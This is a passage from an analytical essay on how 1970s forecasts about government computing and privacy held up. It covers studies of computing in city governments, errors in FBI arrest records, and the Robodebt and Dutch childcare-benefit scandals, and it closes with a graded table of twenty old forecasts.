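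Kraemer and Dutton (1979), in *The Interests Served by Technological Reform*, tested five forecasts about who would gain from computers: professional managers, technicians, elected politicians, all three groups, or whoever already ran the city. In 1976 six investigators studied 42 cities with more than 50,000 people, spending an average of three person-weeks in each. They interviewed officials, read archives and judged whether computing had raised or lowered the influence of each kind of official.

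Computing had changed someone's influence in about 80 per cent of the cities, though usually not by much. Planners and managers each gained influence in about 27 per cent, mayors in 19 per cent and department heads in 18 per cent. City councils were the only group that lost influence more often than they gained it, losing in 20 per cent of the cities and gaining in 5 per cent, or about two cities in this small sample.

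Who gained depended on who was already in charge. Mayors tended to gain where they ran the administration, and professional managers where the council employed them to run it. In large cities, where departments had more independence, planners and departments gained at the top manager's expense. Kraemer and Dutton called this "reinforcement politics" and concluded that computers mostly strengthened existing arrangements. They noted that Westin, in 1972, had also found no sign of information specialists displacing managers.

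This counts against the fear of rule by technicians, but less strongly than it first appears, because by technicians Kraemer and Dutton meant planners trained in statistics and modelling. They did not rate programmers or the companies that built the systems. In the federal programme, software firms made nearly all the technical decisions, and through them many policy decisions, because the cities lacked the expertise. A city can therefore lose some control to a supplier even if the same people stay in charge.

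The hope of rational planning was no better fulfilled. Each kind of official regularly used data banks about residents and the local economy in only about a tenth of the cities. Managers used records about the city's own operations more, and in about half the cities they regularly used them to monitor departments or support a position they had taken. Supporting a position in this way falls short of rational planning, in which the facts would decide the position.

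The investigators rated shifts in influence after a single visit to each city, so they had to reconstruct a change that had taken years. They also knew who ran the city when they judged who had gained, so they may have been inclined to see the powerful as the winners. Ratings made before and after the computers arrived would have been much better evidence. The sample also contained cities with more computing than average, so the percentages do not describe American cities as a whole.

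Researchers still learned more from visits than from questionnaires. When the Irvine group surveyed chief executives by post, the answers were uniformly favourable, and those from a survey of some 2,500 city staff were nearly as favourable. Kling thought people were repeating what they had read in the press, so in interviews he kept asking what exactly had improved until the answers became less tidy. His own case study, of a social-services referral system in Chattanooga, Tennessee, described bureaucratic infighting and failures that IBM's account of the system had left out. Two industry members of the project's advisory board threatened to resign over it, and Kling removed the openly critical language. Kraemer says this changed the paper's style but not its substance.

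### Services and participation

The Irvine group also asked more than 700 city and county governments what they used computers for, and about 80 per cent replied. In *The Political Character of Computerization in Service Organizations*, Kraemer and Kling (1985) sorted 264 known applications by whether they served the public directly and how much control they gave officials. Library lending records, for example, served the public directly and gave officials little control, while a police file of arrest warrants gave them a great deal.

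Direct services with little control made up 19 per cent of the applications available, but only 10 per cent of those that cities had chosen and 16 per cent of those in counties. By 1975 nearly every government in the survey had computerised its accounts, but only about a fifth had computerised libraries and parks. Kraemer and Kling defined public services broadly. They included welfare referral systems, for example, even though these sometimes helped administrators at least as much as applicants.

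These figures are only indirect evidence on participation, since a resident can borrow a library book without having any say in the budget. Kraemer and Kling had no category for systems that let residents influence decisions. But governments that bought so few systems for residents to use were unlikely to be building electronic town meetings, which Mowshowitz later noted had not appeared.

### Arrest records without outcomes

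The 1973 committee worried that arrest records would spread through the FBI's index faster than records of the court outcomes. The Office of Technology Assessment tested this for a 1982 study of criminal-history systems. Kenneth Laudon, a contractor on the study, returned to the subject in *Data quality and due process in large interorganizational record systems* (1986).

The researchers took 400 arrests from records sent out in 1979 by the FBI's Identification Division, which still kept its histories on paper, and another 400 from records sent out from the FBI's computerised file. They asked the local prosecutor in each case to compare the FBI's entry with local records. Some prosecutors did not reply and some arrests could not be checked, which left 168 from the paper file and 165 from the computerised one. The table counts each arrest once, even if its record had several faults.

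| Result | Paper file | Computerised file |
|---|---|---|
| Court outcome missing | 68 (40%) | 48 (29%) |
| Incomplete in some other way | 12 (7%) | 7 (4%) |
| Outcome, charge or sentence wrong | 34 (20%) | 32 (19%) |
| Ambiguous | 11 (7%) | 4 (2%) |
| Complete, accurate and clear | 43 (26%) | 74 (45%) |

The committee's worry was well founded. Fewer than half the checked entries in either file were fully correct, and the FBI had already sent these records to somebody. Courts had 120 days to report an outcome, so a few of the missing outcomes were excusable, but 49 in the paper file and 45 in the computerised one were overdue, including one from a case decided in 1964.

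The true share of missing outcomes was probably higher, because the researchers left out 55 computerised cases for which the prosecutor could find no record. In most of these, the police had dropped the charge before it reached court. But the FBI pointed out that charges often change between arrest and plea bargain, so some of the "wrong" entries reflected how the courts work rather than carelessness.

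Many of these records went to people deciding on a job or a licence. Belair (1985), in *Data Quality of Criminal History Records*, reports that 53 per cent of requests to the Identification Division came from outside criminal justice. A police officer could use an arrest entry to look for fuller information elsewhere, but an employer might simply choose another applicant. The sample does not show how often that happened, or how many of the missing outcomes were convictions rather than acquittals or dropped charges, which would have helped the person.

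Computers seem to have made the records more complete as well as easier to spread. In 1979 states with computerised systems said they received about 71 per cent of court outcomes, against 50 per cent for states that used paper. That gap might exist because better-run states computerised first, but a 1980 audit found a similar one within New York. The state received 80 per cent of outcomes from New York City, which reported by terminal, and 61 per cent from areas that reported by post. Computers could also leave records less complete. Illinois auditors found in 1983 that nearly 59 per cent of 1.24 million arrests had no outcome recorded, partly because the system could not accept outcomes that arrived out of sequence.

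Progress since then has been slow. In 1982, 22 states told the Office of Technology Assessment that they received more than three-quarters of court outcomes. In 2015 Congress's auditor, by then called the Government Accountability Office, reported that 20 states had outcomes for more than three-quarters of their arrest records in 2012. The two questions differed slightly and both relied on the states' own figures, so some improvement may have gone unmeasured. But thirty years of cheaper computers had not solved the problem, because the police, prosecutor and court in each case still had to file reports that matched.

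Private background checks have added errors of their own. In 2024 the sociologists Sarah Lageson and Robert Stewart compared commercial checks on 101 people with official state records. Half or more of the people had at least one false entry against them, depending on the type of check, and about nine in ten had something missing. The sample is too small to estimate a national rate. Missing court outcomes were again among the main faults.

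### Old systems still in use

Around the end of Carter's presidency, the National Academies' *Some Key Issues in the Public Sector* cited reports that much of the federal government's computing equipment dated from the mid-1960s or earlier. Many forecasters had assumed that governments would soon use whatever the best machines could offer. The reports did not separate the most important systems from minor ones, so nobody knew how serious the problem was.

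The chapter blamed slow purchasing rules, senior officials who did not understand the technology, and a shortage of technical help. It added that privacy disputes had "stymied, for good or ill, a great number of proposed system procurements". The critics' warnings were therefore one reason government computers advanced more slowly than the critics and others had forecast.

Some systems from that period lasted much longer than planned. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office found that the tax authority's main file on individual taxpayers still ran on code about 56 years old. The Defense Department was coordinating its nuclear forces with a 1970s IBM computer that used eight-inch floppy disks, which the Air Force replaced in 2019. In April 2020, as unemployment claims surged during the pandemic, the governor of New Jersey appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language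 from 1959.

An old system can still be a good one, and replacing a working tax file is risky. But old equipment did not protect people from having their records linked. Computer matching spread in the early 1980s, when much of the federal government's equipment was already out of date.

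## Inquiries into automated decisions that harmed people

Researchers who checked police files could count the errors, but they seldom learned what happened to the people concerned. Public inquiries are better at finding this out, because they can make officials testify and hand over emails. They are the best test of a warning in Caspar Weinberger's foreword to the 1973 report of the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Automated Personal Data Systems. Weinberger wanted accurate, easily retrieved records on everyone who received benefits, but he feared that some systems would be "oversimplified solutions to complex problems" and that their victims would be "some of our most disadvantaged citizens".

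He gave no date and did not estimate how many systems would fail, so later cases can only show whether the harm took the form he expected. Two of the most thoroughly investigated cases come from Australia and the Netherlands. Both involved automated decisions, meaning decisions about people that a computer makes or largely determines by applying rules or a model to records.

### How Robodebt created false debts

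Australia's Department of Human Services ran the scheme known as Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. The department compared the earnings people had reported to it with those their employers had reported to the tax office. It had done this kind of computer matching for years, but before Robodebt a discrepancy only led an official to open the file and, if necessary, contact the employer. Officials had reviewed about 20,000 files a year, according to the royal commission's overview, which *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces at length. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week.

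The notice asked the person to go online and explain the discrepancy. If the person did not reply, or confirmed the employer's total, the computer spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole tax year. But the law based each benefit payment on what the person had actually earned in that fortnight.

Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, loses the job, and claims benefit for the second half, correctly reporting no income. Income averaging treats this person as having earned A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 on benefit. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. The computer would calculate that the person should have received only A$50 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of A$5,850, which the scheme's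 10 per cent penalty would raise to A$6,435, although the person owes nothing. Averaging also understates the person's earnings in the first half of the year, but this does not offset the error because no benefit was paid in those months.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone with the same pay all year, so the mistakes fell on people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the data for the royal commission, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially at risk because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. Weinberger's description fits closely in this respect.

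The department left people to disprove the debts. They had to find payslips from up to five years earlier, although its website had told them to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had since closed. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Pilots in 2015 had already shown that about 60 per cent of people did not respond, perhaps often because they had moved. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those it had put through the online system.

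The department defended itself by pointing out that about 80 per cent of its first letters had led to a debt, which critics took to mean a 20 per cent error rate. Neither figure measures accuracy, because a debt based on averaging counted as a success even if the person owed nothing. The department had better evidence from a test in 2014. Just over 95 per cent of the averaged debts in that test differed from the amount staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That percentage counts small differences the same as large ones, but it was ample reason to find out more before sending any letters.

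In November 2019 the government settled a case brought by the debtor Deanna Amato, and the Federal Court declared that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. The government later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off a further A$1.751 billion. The briefing *Accountability and justice* estimates that the department had raised debts against about 433,000 people. Several people with alleged debts had died by suicide, and by July 2017 a minister knew that the families of at least two of them considered the scheme a factor.

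### Why officials ignored the warnings

Lawyers at a second department, Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advised in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with that law. In February 2015 officials told Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, that the plan would require new legislation, and he approved further work on it. The proposal that reached a Cabinet committee in March did not mention averaging and stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

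The royal commission mainly blamed pressure to save money. The government expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt. Ministers talked publicly about cracking down on welfare cheats, although the commission found that fraud was minuscule. Officials were reluctant to bring their superiors bad news, and a brief about the disappointing pilots never went to the head of the department in writing. When Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, emailed the department's head in January 2017 to explain what was going wrong, the head failed to engage with her concerns.

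Outside checks did not stop the scheme either. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, asked for any legal advice on averaging. The Department of Social Services at first withheld its 2014 advice and sent only new advice, which supported averaging "as a last resort" without citing any statute or case. When the Ombudsman pressed for the earlier advice, officials falsely said that the scheme had changed since 2014. The Ombudsman's report was largely favourable, and ministers quoted it for years. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted an opinion that averaging was not permissible, but the department never asked the firm to finalise it.

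The appeals tribunal gave the clearest warnings by repeatedly cancelling debts because income averaging could not prove them. The Department of Human Services obeyed each ruling for the person who had appealed, did not challenge the reasoning, and went on averaging everybody else's income. The tribunal did not publish these rulings, so other debtors could not learn from them. When a woman named Masterton took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging.

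Some of those who defended Robodebt may not have known it was unlawful. Two of its early planners relied on a section of the law that permitted averaging only in narrow circumstances, and they may have misread it in good faith. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people whom the royal commission had referred to it. It found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading colleagues at Social Services who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. The Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer the two officials to prosecutors, because there was too little admissible evidence to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt.

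### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance, and parents had to show afterwards that they had paid the rest of the bill themselves. If a parent could not document all of that contribution, the authority often reclaimed the entire benefit. Suppose a year's childcare costs €10,000, the benefit covers 90 per cent, and the parent can prove payments of only €9,500. Under a proportionate rule, the authority would reduce the benefit from €9,000 to €8,550 and reclaim €450. It reclaimed the full €9,000 under the all-or-nothing rule.

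Between 2004 and 2019, parents had to repay their childcare benefit in full, sometimes because of the smallest mistakes, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The authority could also refuse an affordable repayment plan to anyone it accused of intent or gross negligence. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple who had to repay €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. Penalties raised their debt from €30,000 to €170,000, and a court placed their two daughters in care.

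From 2013 the authority used a risk-selection model to help choose whom to check. Its developers trained it on past applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, so that it could identify the characteristics associated with mistakes. It then gave each new or changed application a score between 0 and 1. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores, but the system did not show them why it had selected a family. Until October 2018, one of the characteristics was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

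In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority had processed data on nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way, both in the model and in searches for organised fraud. The tax authority had also kept records of the second nationalities of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens after it should have deleted them. The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021.

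The model was not the only cause of the harm, because officials were already ruining families before they had it. Some later cases also began without it. In 2014, for example, officials suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven of fraud and stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used it. A model that picked the wrong families would have done much less damage if families who made a small mistake had only had to repay a small amount.

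In *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives blamed the law and the officials who applied it, and concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. According to AP, the report found that "an administrative error without malicious intent" could be enough to start a fraud investigation. The government resigned in January 2021. A second House inquiry examined how the violations could have happened. Its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024), criticised ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority.

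The courts' role makes the Dutch case different from Robodebt. The Netherlands' highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, so officials who applied it had legal support. But in 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, warned internally that the authority had acted wrongly towards the Eindhoven parents and should compensate them. Her superiors disregarded her advice.

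The harm to children is harder to measure. Authorities removed between about 1,600 and 3,104 children from affected families, depending on the count. A commission that studied these families found that sudden debt and poverty had destabilised them, according to one of its members in Leiden University's *Public Administration student Benito investigated benefits scandal* (2025). But Statistics Netherlands compared affected families with otherwise similar ones in 2022 and found no sign that the affair had made removal more likely on average. The affair may still have contributed to removals in particular families, but the totals do not show how many it caused.

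### The same mistake in Michigan

Michigan had made much the same mistake two years before Australia. From October 2013 its unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to look for fraud. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the system could spread them evenly over the weeks, so that someone who lost a job halfway through a quarter seemed to be working while claiming benefit. It sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and treated a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. The penalty could be four times the supposed overpayment. The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the computer had made without human involvement, and reversed 93 per cent. In 2022 the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

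### Compensation and reform

The parties settled Australia's first class action over Robodebt for A$112 million before the royal commission uncovered what officials had known. In June 2026 a judge approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. The scheme was meant to save money, but SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts its total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. In September parliament exempted the new payments from tax and from the income tests for benefits, as OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records.

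The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It wanted people subject to automated decisions to have a clear way to seek a review, a plain explanation of the process, and rules that independent experts can inspect. It also suggested a body to audit such systems. The government accepted 56 recommendations, at least in principle, according to Services Australia, the agency that replaced the Department of Human Services. But in the two on automated decisions, the commission asked the government only to "consider" a new legal framework and an auditor, so the government could accept both recommendations without promising to create either. Reforms to the budget process and to agencies' dealings with the Ombudsman have gone further, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission thought these should prevent the misconduct it had found.

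The Netherlands abandoned all-or-nothing recovery, stopped using the model in 2020, and set up a public register of government algorithms. It also promised each recognised victim at least €30,000. According to a ministerial letter in Officiële bekendmakingen, officials had assessed all of the some 69,000 applications by the end of 2025. Figures published by the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer (2026), show that recognised victims received about €40,400 on average and more than €1.7 billion in total.

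The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 people compensated were not victims. *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (NL Times, 2026) explains that the government had accepted parents as victims if they had received no letter before their benefit stopped. Officials had records showing that many did receive one, but their superiors would not let them use them, partly for fear of treating parents unfairly again. NRC relied on seven unnamed sources and internal documents, and the ministry replied that nobody could know the number without reassessing every file. If NRC is right, the mistaken payments came to at least €600 million, and 44,000 is a poor estimate of how many families the affair harmed.

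### Which causes the forecasters foresaw

| Cause | 1970s forecast or warning | Robodebt | Dutch affair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data unsuited to the decision | The 1973 committee wanted data "reliable enough" for each intended use | Yearly or part-yearly pay used to judge fortnightly benefits | Missing paperwork taken as a sign of fraud |
| Rigid rules | The 1973 committee described systems with no room for unusual cases | One formula for steady and irregular work | Full repayment for a partial mistake |
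| Reversed burden of proof | The 1973 committee found this in at least one state's use of the driver register | People had to disprove the debt | Parents had to prove every payment |
| Decisions nobody can explain | Weizenbaum, 1972 and 1976 | Debtors had no explanation, but officials knew the rule | Officials did not know why the model had chosen a family |
| Officials persisting after legal warnings | Only in general terms | Yes | Yes, though the courts supported the main rule |
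| A model that learns whom to suspect | Not for government benefits | No | Yes |

The forecast about data needs some qualification. Robodebt made some plain errors, such as counting a job twice when an employer's name appeared in two forms, but most of the false debts came from yearly totals that could be correct. An audit that checked each figure against the employer's books would have found nothing wrong, even though a yearly total cannot show what someone earned in a fortnight. The 1973 committee worded this point well when it asked whether data were reliable enough for a particular use.

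Robodebt fits Weizenbaum's theory of surrendered judgement less well. He expected officials to follow rules that nobody understood, but the averaging rule can be explained in one sentence, and staff, lawyers and tribunal members all identified its flaw. The department continued because of money, careers and politics, and a simpler program would not have changed that. The Dutch model is closer to what he described, although people wrote the repayment rule that caused most of the harm.

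Some forecasters did expect officials to behave badly. Vance Packard described a bureaucrat "obsessed with efficiency", a motive similar to the budget pressure behind Robodebt, and the 1973 committee wanted penalties for anyone who punished a whistleblower. But the committee relied on people to discover errors and on courts to stop unlawful practices. In Australia, people received notices, could submit corrections and won appeals, yet the department kept applying the same method to everyone else. A right to correct one's own record does little against a faulty rule, because each successful correction leaves the rule in place. The 1977 commission came closer to anticipating this problem when it called enforcement by individuals ineffective and asked for an independent body. However, Australia's Ombudsman was independent, and officials misled him.

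Statistical profiling already existed in the 1970s. American lenders scored credit applicants, and federal rules of 1977 set conditions for scoring systems based on past borrowers. The 1973 committee had also seen a health system that identified "high risk" patients. But in most of the warnings about government, an official chose the characteristic to search for, as the welfare department did in Project Match when it looked for federal employees on the welfare rolls. None of the main forecasters seems to have described a benefits office whose computer flagged families as suspicious without an official choosing what to look for.

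That difference matters because a model can make past bias look like evidence. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 parents, and 10 per cent of each group make a mistake. If officials randomly check half of the first group and a tenth of the second, they will find about 50 mistakes in the first and 10 in the second. A model trained on those results that counts unchecked applications as correct will rate the first group as five times riskier. Officials who follow its ratings will then check that group even more. This can happen without anyone intending to discriminate, and removing nationality from the data may not prevent it if income or neighbourhood gives similar information.

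### How often do automated benefits fail?

Governments hold inquiries into disasters, so inquiries cannot show what share of automated systems cause harm. The Netherlands will pay 8.3 million benefits in 2026, worth about €22 billion, to more than six million households, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). Dividing the 44,000 compensated parents by the number of benefits would not give a failure rate, because the parents' cases built up over some 15 years and a payment that nobody complains about may still be wrong.

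Programmes that researchers have audited routinely provide better evidence. American school districts compare enrolment lists with food stamp records and give free meals to children who appear in both, without asking their parents to apply. By the late 2010s this reached more than nine in ten school-age children in households that received food stamps. Studies for the Department of Agriculture have found fewer eligibility mistakes among these children than among those whose parents applied. Parents usually have to apply if the comparison misses their child, and a child matched by mistake gets free meals.

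The American tax authority also used its existing records to send about 160 million pandemic payments in the spring of 2020. Congress's auditor found that about 1.1 million of them, or roughly 0.7 per cent, had gone to people who had died. The payments missed many poor people who did not file tax returns, and that September the authority wrote to about nine million people who might not have claimed the money. Like Robodebt, the programme worked worst for people whose lives did not fit the tax records, but it left them without a payment they could still claim rather than in debt.

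## Which kinds of forecast failed

How well the 1970s forecasts seem to have aged depends heavily on which ones people remember and how generously they read them. Some warnings seem accurate after the benefit scandals in Australia and the Netherlands, while others seem mistaken because there is no single federal dossier on every American. It is fairer to set the grading rules before looking at the outcomes, and to apply them to dull forecasts as well as famous ones.

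### How to grade an old forecast

A grader has to start from what the forecaster said. Thomas Watson's supposed prediction that the world would buy only five computers is one of the best-known failures in computing. According to Caslon Analytics' *forecasting*, IBM traces the story to its 1953 annual meeting, where Watson's son said that the company had expected five orders for one model from a sales trip and had received 18. Forecasters also revise genuine forecasts, as Weizenbaum did with his about speech recognition between 1972 and 1976. It seems fair to grade the later version if the forecaster made the change before knowing the outcome.

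Forecast dates need some leeway. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) allowed a margin of 30 per cent of the time between making the forecast and the date it predicted, so a 1968 forecast about 1975 gets about two years either way. A forecast also fails under this rule if the event happens earlier than the margin allows.

Some forecasts depended on conditions that were not met. Westin warned in 1974 that systems would be costly to alter if Congress put off acting, but Congress passed the Privacy Act that year, so his warning cannot fairly be called wrong. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare committee expected lawsuits to enforce its code, but Congress left out the plan's punitive damages.

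People grading old forecasts also need to look for ones that are rarely quoted, because forgotten papers are a better guide to what officials expected than a list of famous blunders. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum describes a 1962 paper by Orrin Clotworthy, a Central Intelligence Agency analyst, who speculated that by 2000 a computer could act as a "stand-in brain" to predict how foreign leaders would behave. He thought that storing the information might be difficult but getting it would be fairly easy.

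Five verdicts cover most cases:

- Right: the event happened within the period allowed.
- Right but late: the event happened after that period.
- Wrong: the event did not happen, or the forecaster's figures were far off.
- Averted: people acted on the warning and stopped the thing it was about.
- Too vague: the wording does not make clear what would count as a failure.

### What earlier studies found

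Mullins's team took 769 forecasts, each looking at least ten years ahead, from 16 documents. They could check 435, and 152 of those (35 per cent) came true within the margin. Forecasts that extended measured trends did fairly well, at 48 per cent. Only 16 per cent of forecasts based on expert opinion came true, but almost all the expert forecasts came from Rand's 1964 study, so the result cannot show whether expert panels generally forecast poorly or only that one did.

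Two studies graded forecasts from *The Year 2000* (1967), by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Mullins counted 12 successes among 32 forecasts, or 38 per cent. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked a panel to judge the book's list of 100 technical innovations. The panel rated fewer than half of the list good and timely, but about 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communication. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, puts the overall share at about 45 per cent and notes that the eight panellists differed greatly in how many forecasts they accepted. He also thinks Kahn and Wiener expected 90 to 95 per cent to come true. If so, they were badly overconfident, even though many of their forecasts were good.

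Graders can also change a score by how they treat unclear cases. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports on non-fiction forecasts by three science fiction writers. One of them, Isaac Asimov, got 23 right and 29 wrong, and 14 were ambiguous or near misses. Karnofsky leaves out the 14 and gives Asimov 44 per cent, but counting them as misses would reduce that to 35 per cent.

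Karnofsky's figures also show that forecasts about machines were right more often than forecasts about their effects. Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein together got 110 of 216 clear-cut forecasts about technology itself right (51 per cent), but only 61 of 173 about how technology would interact with the economy or culture (35 per cent). In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) found the same pattern among earlier American forecasters, and that expertise made little difference. Most of the debate about government computers concerned their effects, which were harder to forecast.

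### The cost of the Privacy Act

In 1974 the Office of Management and Budget expected the Privacy Act to cost $100 million over two years to set up, and $200 million to $300 million a year to run for the first four to five years. The Privacy Protection Study Commission reports the office's later figures as $29.5 million for setting up and $36.6 million for the first year of operation. The estimates were therefore 3.4 times the reported set-up cost and 5.5 to 8.2 times the reported first-year running cost.

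These ratios compare costs over different periods. The reported set-up cost covers only the nine months before the act took effect. If agencies had spent at that rate for two years, the total would have been about $79 million, which is not far from the estimate. The reported running costs cover one year, while the estimate covered four or five. But to average even $200 million a year over four years, running costs would have had to average about $254 million in the last three, or seven times the first year's figure. The office's estimate of running costs was almost certainly far too high, but its set-up estimate may have been much closer.

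The reported costs are also uncertain. GAO's *Data on Privacy Act and Freedom of Information Act* (1978) covered 13 federal agencies and found that few kept detailed records of what the two laws cost them. Another GAO report, *Agencies' Implementation of and Compliance With the Privacy Act Can Be Improved*, gives an estimate of $9.4 million for recording disclosures in the year to September 1976, about a quarter of the first-year total. Even if agencies spent twice what they reported, the lowest forecast of running costs would still have been 2.7 times the actual figure. The commission found that agencies' fears of a flood of requests and a heavy administrative burden had generally proved unwarranted.

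### Twenty forecasts graded

The table gives each forecast two grades. Under the strict reading, every part of the wording must hold, and an undated forecast has ten years to come true. Under the lenient reading, only the main point must hold, and an undated forecast has until the end of 2026. In both readings, "a few years" means about five, and the time limit for a forecast about a future technology starts when the technology exists.

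| Type | Forecast | What happened | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical barriers | Department of Health, Education, and Welfare committee, 1973: a national dossier file is "currently remote" | Nobody built one in the next few years | Right | Right |
| Technical barriers | Westin and Baker, 1973: nothing foreseeable in the 1970s will alter the considerations behind the debate | Large-scale matching began in 1977 but mostly grew later | Too vague | Right |
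| Technical barriers | Westin and Baker, 1973: sharing data will get easier and cheaper in the 1970s | Computing costs fell fourfold in the decade | Right | Right |
| Technical barriers | O'Neill, 1971: computers will do 100 million to a billion or more operations a second by 1980–85 | One could do nearly two billion in 1985 | Right | Right |
| Timing | Rand, 1964: a central data store with wide access will be in use between 1971 and 1991 | Lawyers had one in 1973, the public in the 1990s | Too vague | Right |
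| Timing | Westin, 1968: roadside cameras will check number plates against police lists by 1975 | Some American towns did this from about 2009 | Right but late | Right but late |
| Timing | Swedish government, 1973: computerised registers will increase by about 500 a year | The regulator had about 20,000 applications by 1979 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Institutional drift | Gallagher, 1966: a statistical data centre could turn into a store of dossiers | The centre never opened | Averted | Averted |
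| Institutional drift | Department of Health, Education, and Welfare committee, 1973: the Social Security number could spread through many small decisions | Congress and agencies extended it one programme at a time | Right | Right |
| Institutional drift | French commission, 1975: agencies will build large files and link some within a few years | The files came soon, but the links took decades | Right but late | Right but late |
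| Institutional drift | Privacy Protection Study Commission, 1977: connecting many small systems will gradually erode liberty | The connections spread, but nobody can measure the erosion | Too vague | Right |
| Strength of safeguards | Budget office, 1974: the Privacy Act will cost $200–300 million a year to run | It cost about $37 million in the first year | Wrong | Wrong |
| Strength of safeguards | French commission, 1975: banning a common number would give an "illusory" guarantee | Restrictions seem to have slowed routine linking in France and Germany | Wrong | Wrong |
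| Harm to individuals | Department of Health, Education, and Welfare committee, 1973: arrest records will spread faster than court outcomes | In 1979, 29 to 40 per cent of sampled arrests had no outcome | Right | Right |
| Harm to individuals | Weinberger, 1973: some oversimplified systems will hurt disadvantaged people | Massachusetts, Michigan and Robodebt | Too vague | Right |
| Efficiency and power | Promoters of city systems, 1970: cities will integrate their records and others will copy them | Two cities finished 32 of 223 planned parts, and nobody copied a whole system | Wrong | Wrong |
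| Efficiency and power | Mowshowitz, 1976: a universal computer network will make government "omniscient" | By his own account, this had not happened by 2024 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Efficiency and power | Weizenbaum, 1976: large organisations will use speech recognition for snooping | The National Security Agency did | Right | Right |
| Private companies | Westin and Baker, 1973: one or two systems will dominate bank accounts, charge cards and travel bookings | Broadly true of cards and bookings, but not of bank accounts | Wrong | Right |
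| Private companies | Privacy Protection Study Commission, 1977: economic incentives will restrain companies more easily than government | Customers' choices gave weak protection, but nobody has a fair comparison with government | Too vague | Wrong |

The totals are:

| Verdict | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 6 | 11 |
| Right but late | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | 6 | 6 |
| Averted | 1 | 1 |
| Too vague | 5 | 0 |

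On the strict reading, 6 of the 20 forecasts succeeded, or 30 per cent. If the vague and averted ones are left out, as Karnofsky leaves out ambiguous cases, the figure is 6 of 14, or 43 per cent. On the lenient reading, with late forecasts counted as successes, it is 13 of 20, or 65 per cent. Someone could therefore use the same table to argue that the forecasters did badly or well. Both readings give six wrong forecasts, but not the same six, because a lenient grader does not mark Westin and Baker wrong for including bank accounts but does mark the commission wrong for trusting economic incentives.

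Forecasts about technical barriers did best. Three of the four were strictly right, compared with three of the other 16. This fits Wise's finding that effects are harder to predict than machines, although the numbers are small. All three forecasts that officials and promoters made about their own programmes were wrong. Swedish officials underestimated the number of registers, the budget office overestimated costs, and the promoters of city systems overestimated the systems' success. These forecasts were also unusually specific, which made the mistakes easy to see.

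Karnofsky's graders rated difficulty from 1, for something people already generally knew, to 5, for a forecast with no trend behind it. Three of the six strict successes were easy because they only required assuming that existing trends would continue. Computers were already getting faster and cheaper, and use of the Social Security number had been spreading for decades. Weizenbaum's forecast was harder because he had to infer what an agency would do with a tool that did not yet work well enough to use.

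### Did forecasters overestimate technical barriers?

The forecasts mostly did not fail within the years they covered. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare committee made its forecast for the "next few years", a period that ended in about 1978, when Project Match had only just shown what an agency could do by comparing two sets of tapes. Matching did not become routine until about 1985, and a legislator who still relied on the committee's judgement by then was applying it to years it did not cover.

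The criticism of the committee's and Westin and Baker's reasoning is fair. The committee overstated the difficulty of matching records, and Westin and Baker probably gave rules too much credit for restraint that came partly from cost. But Westin and Baker correctly forecast that sharing would become cheaper.

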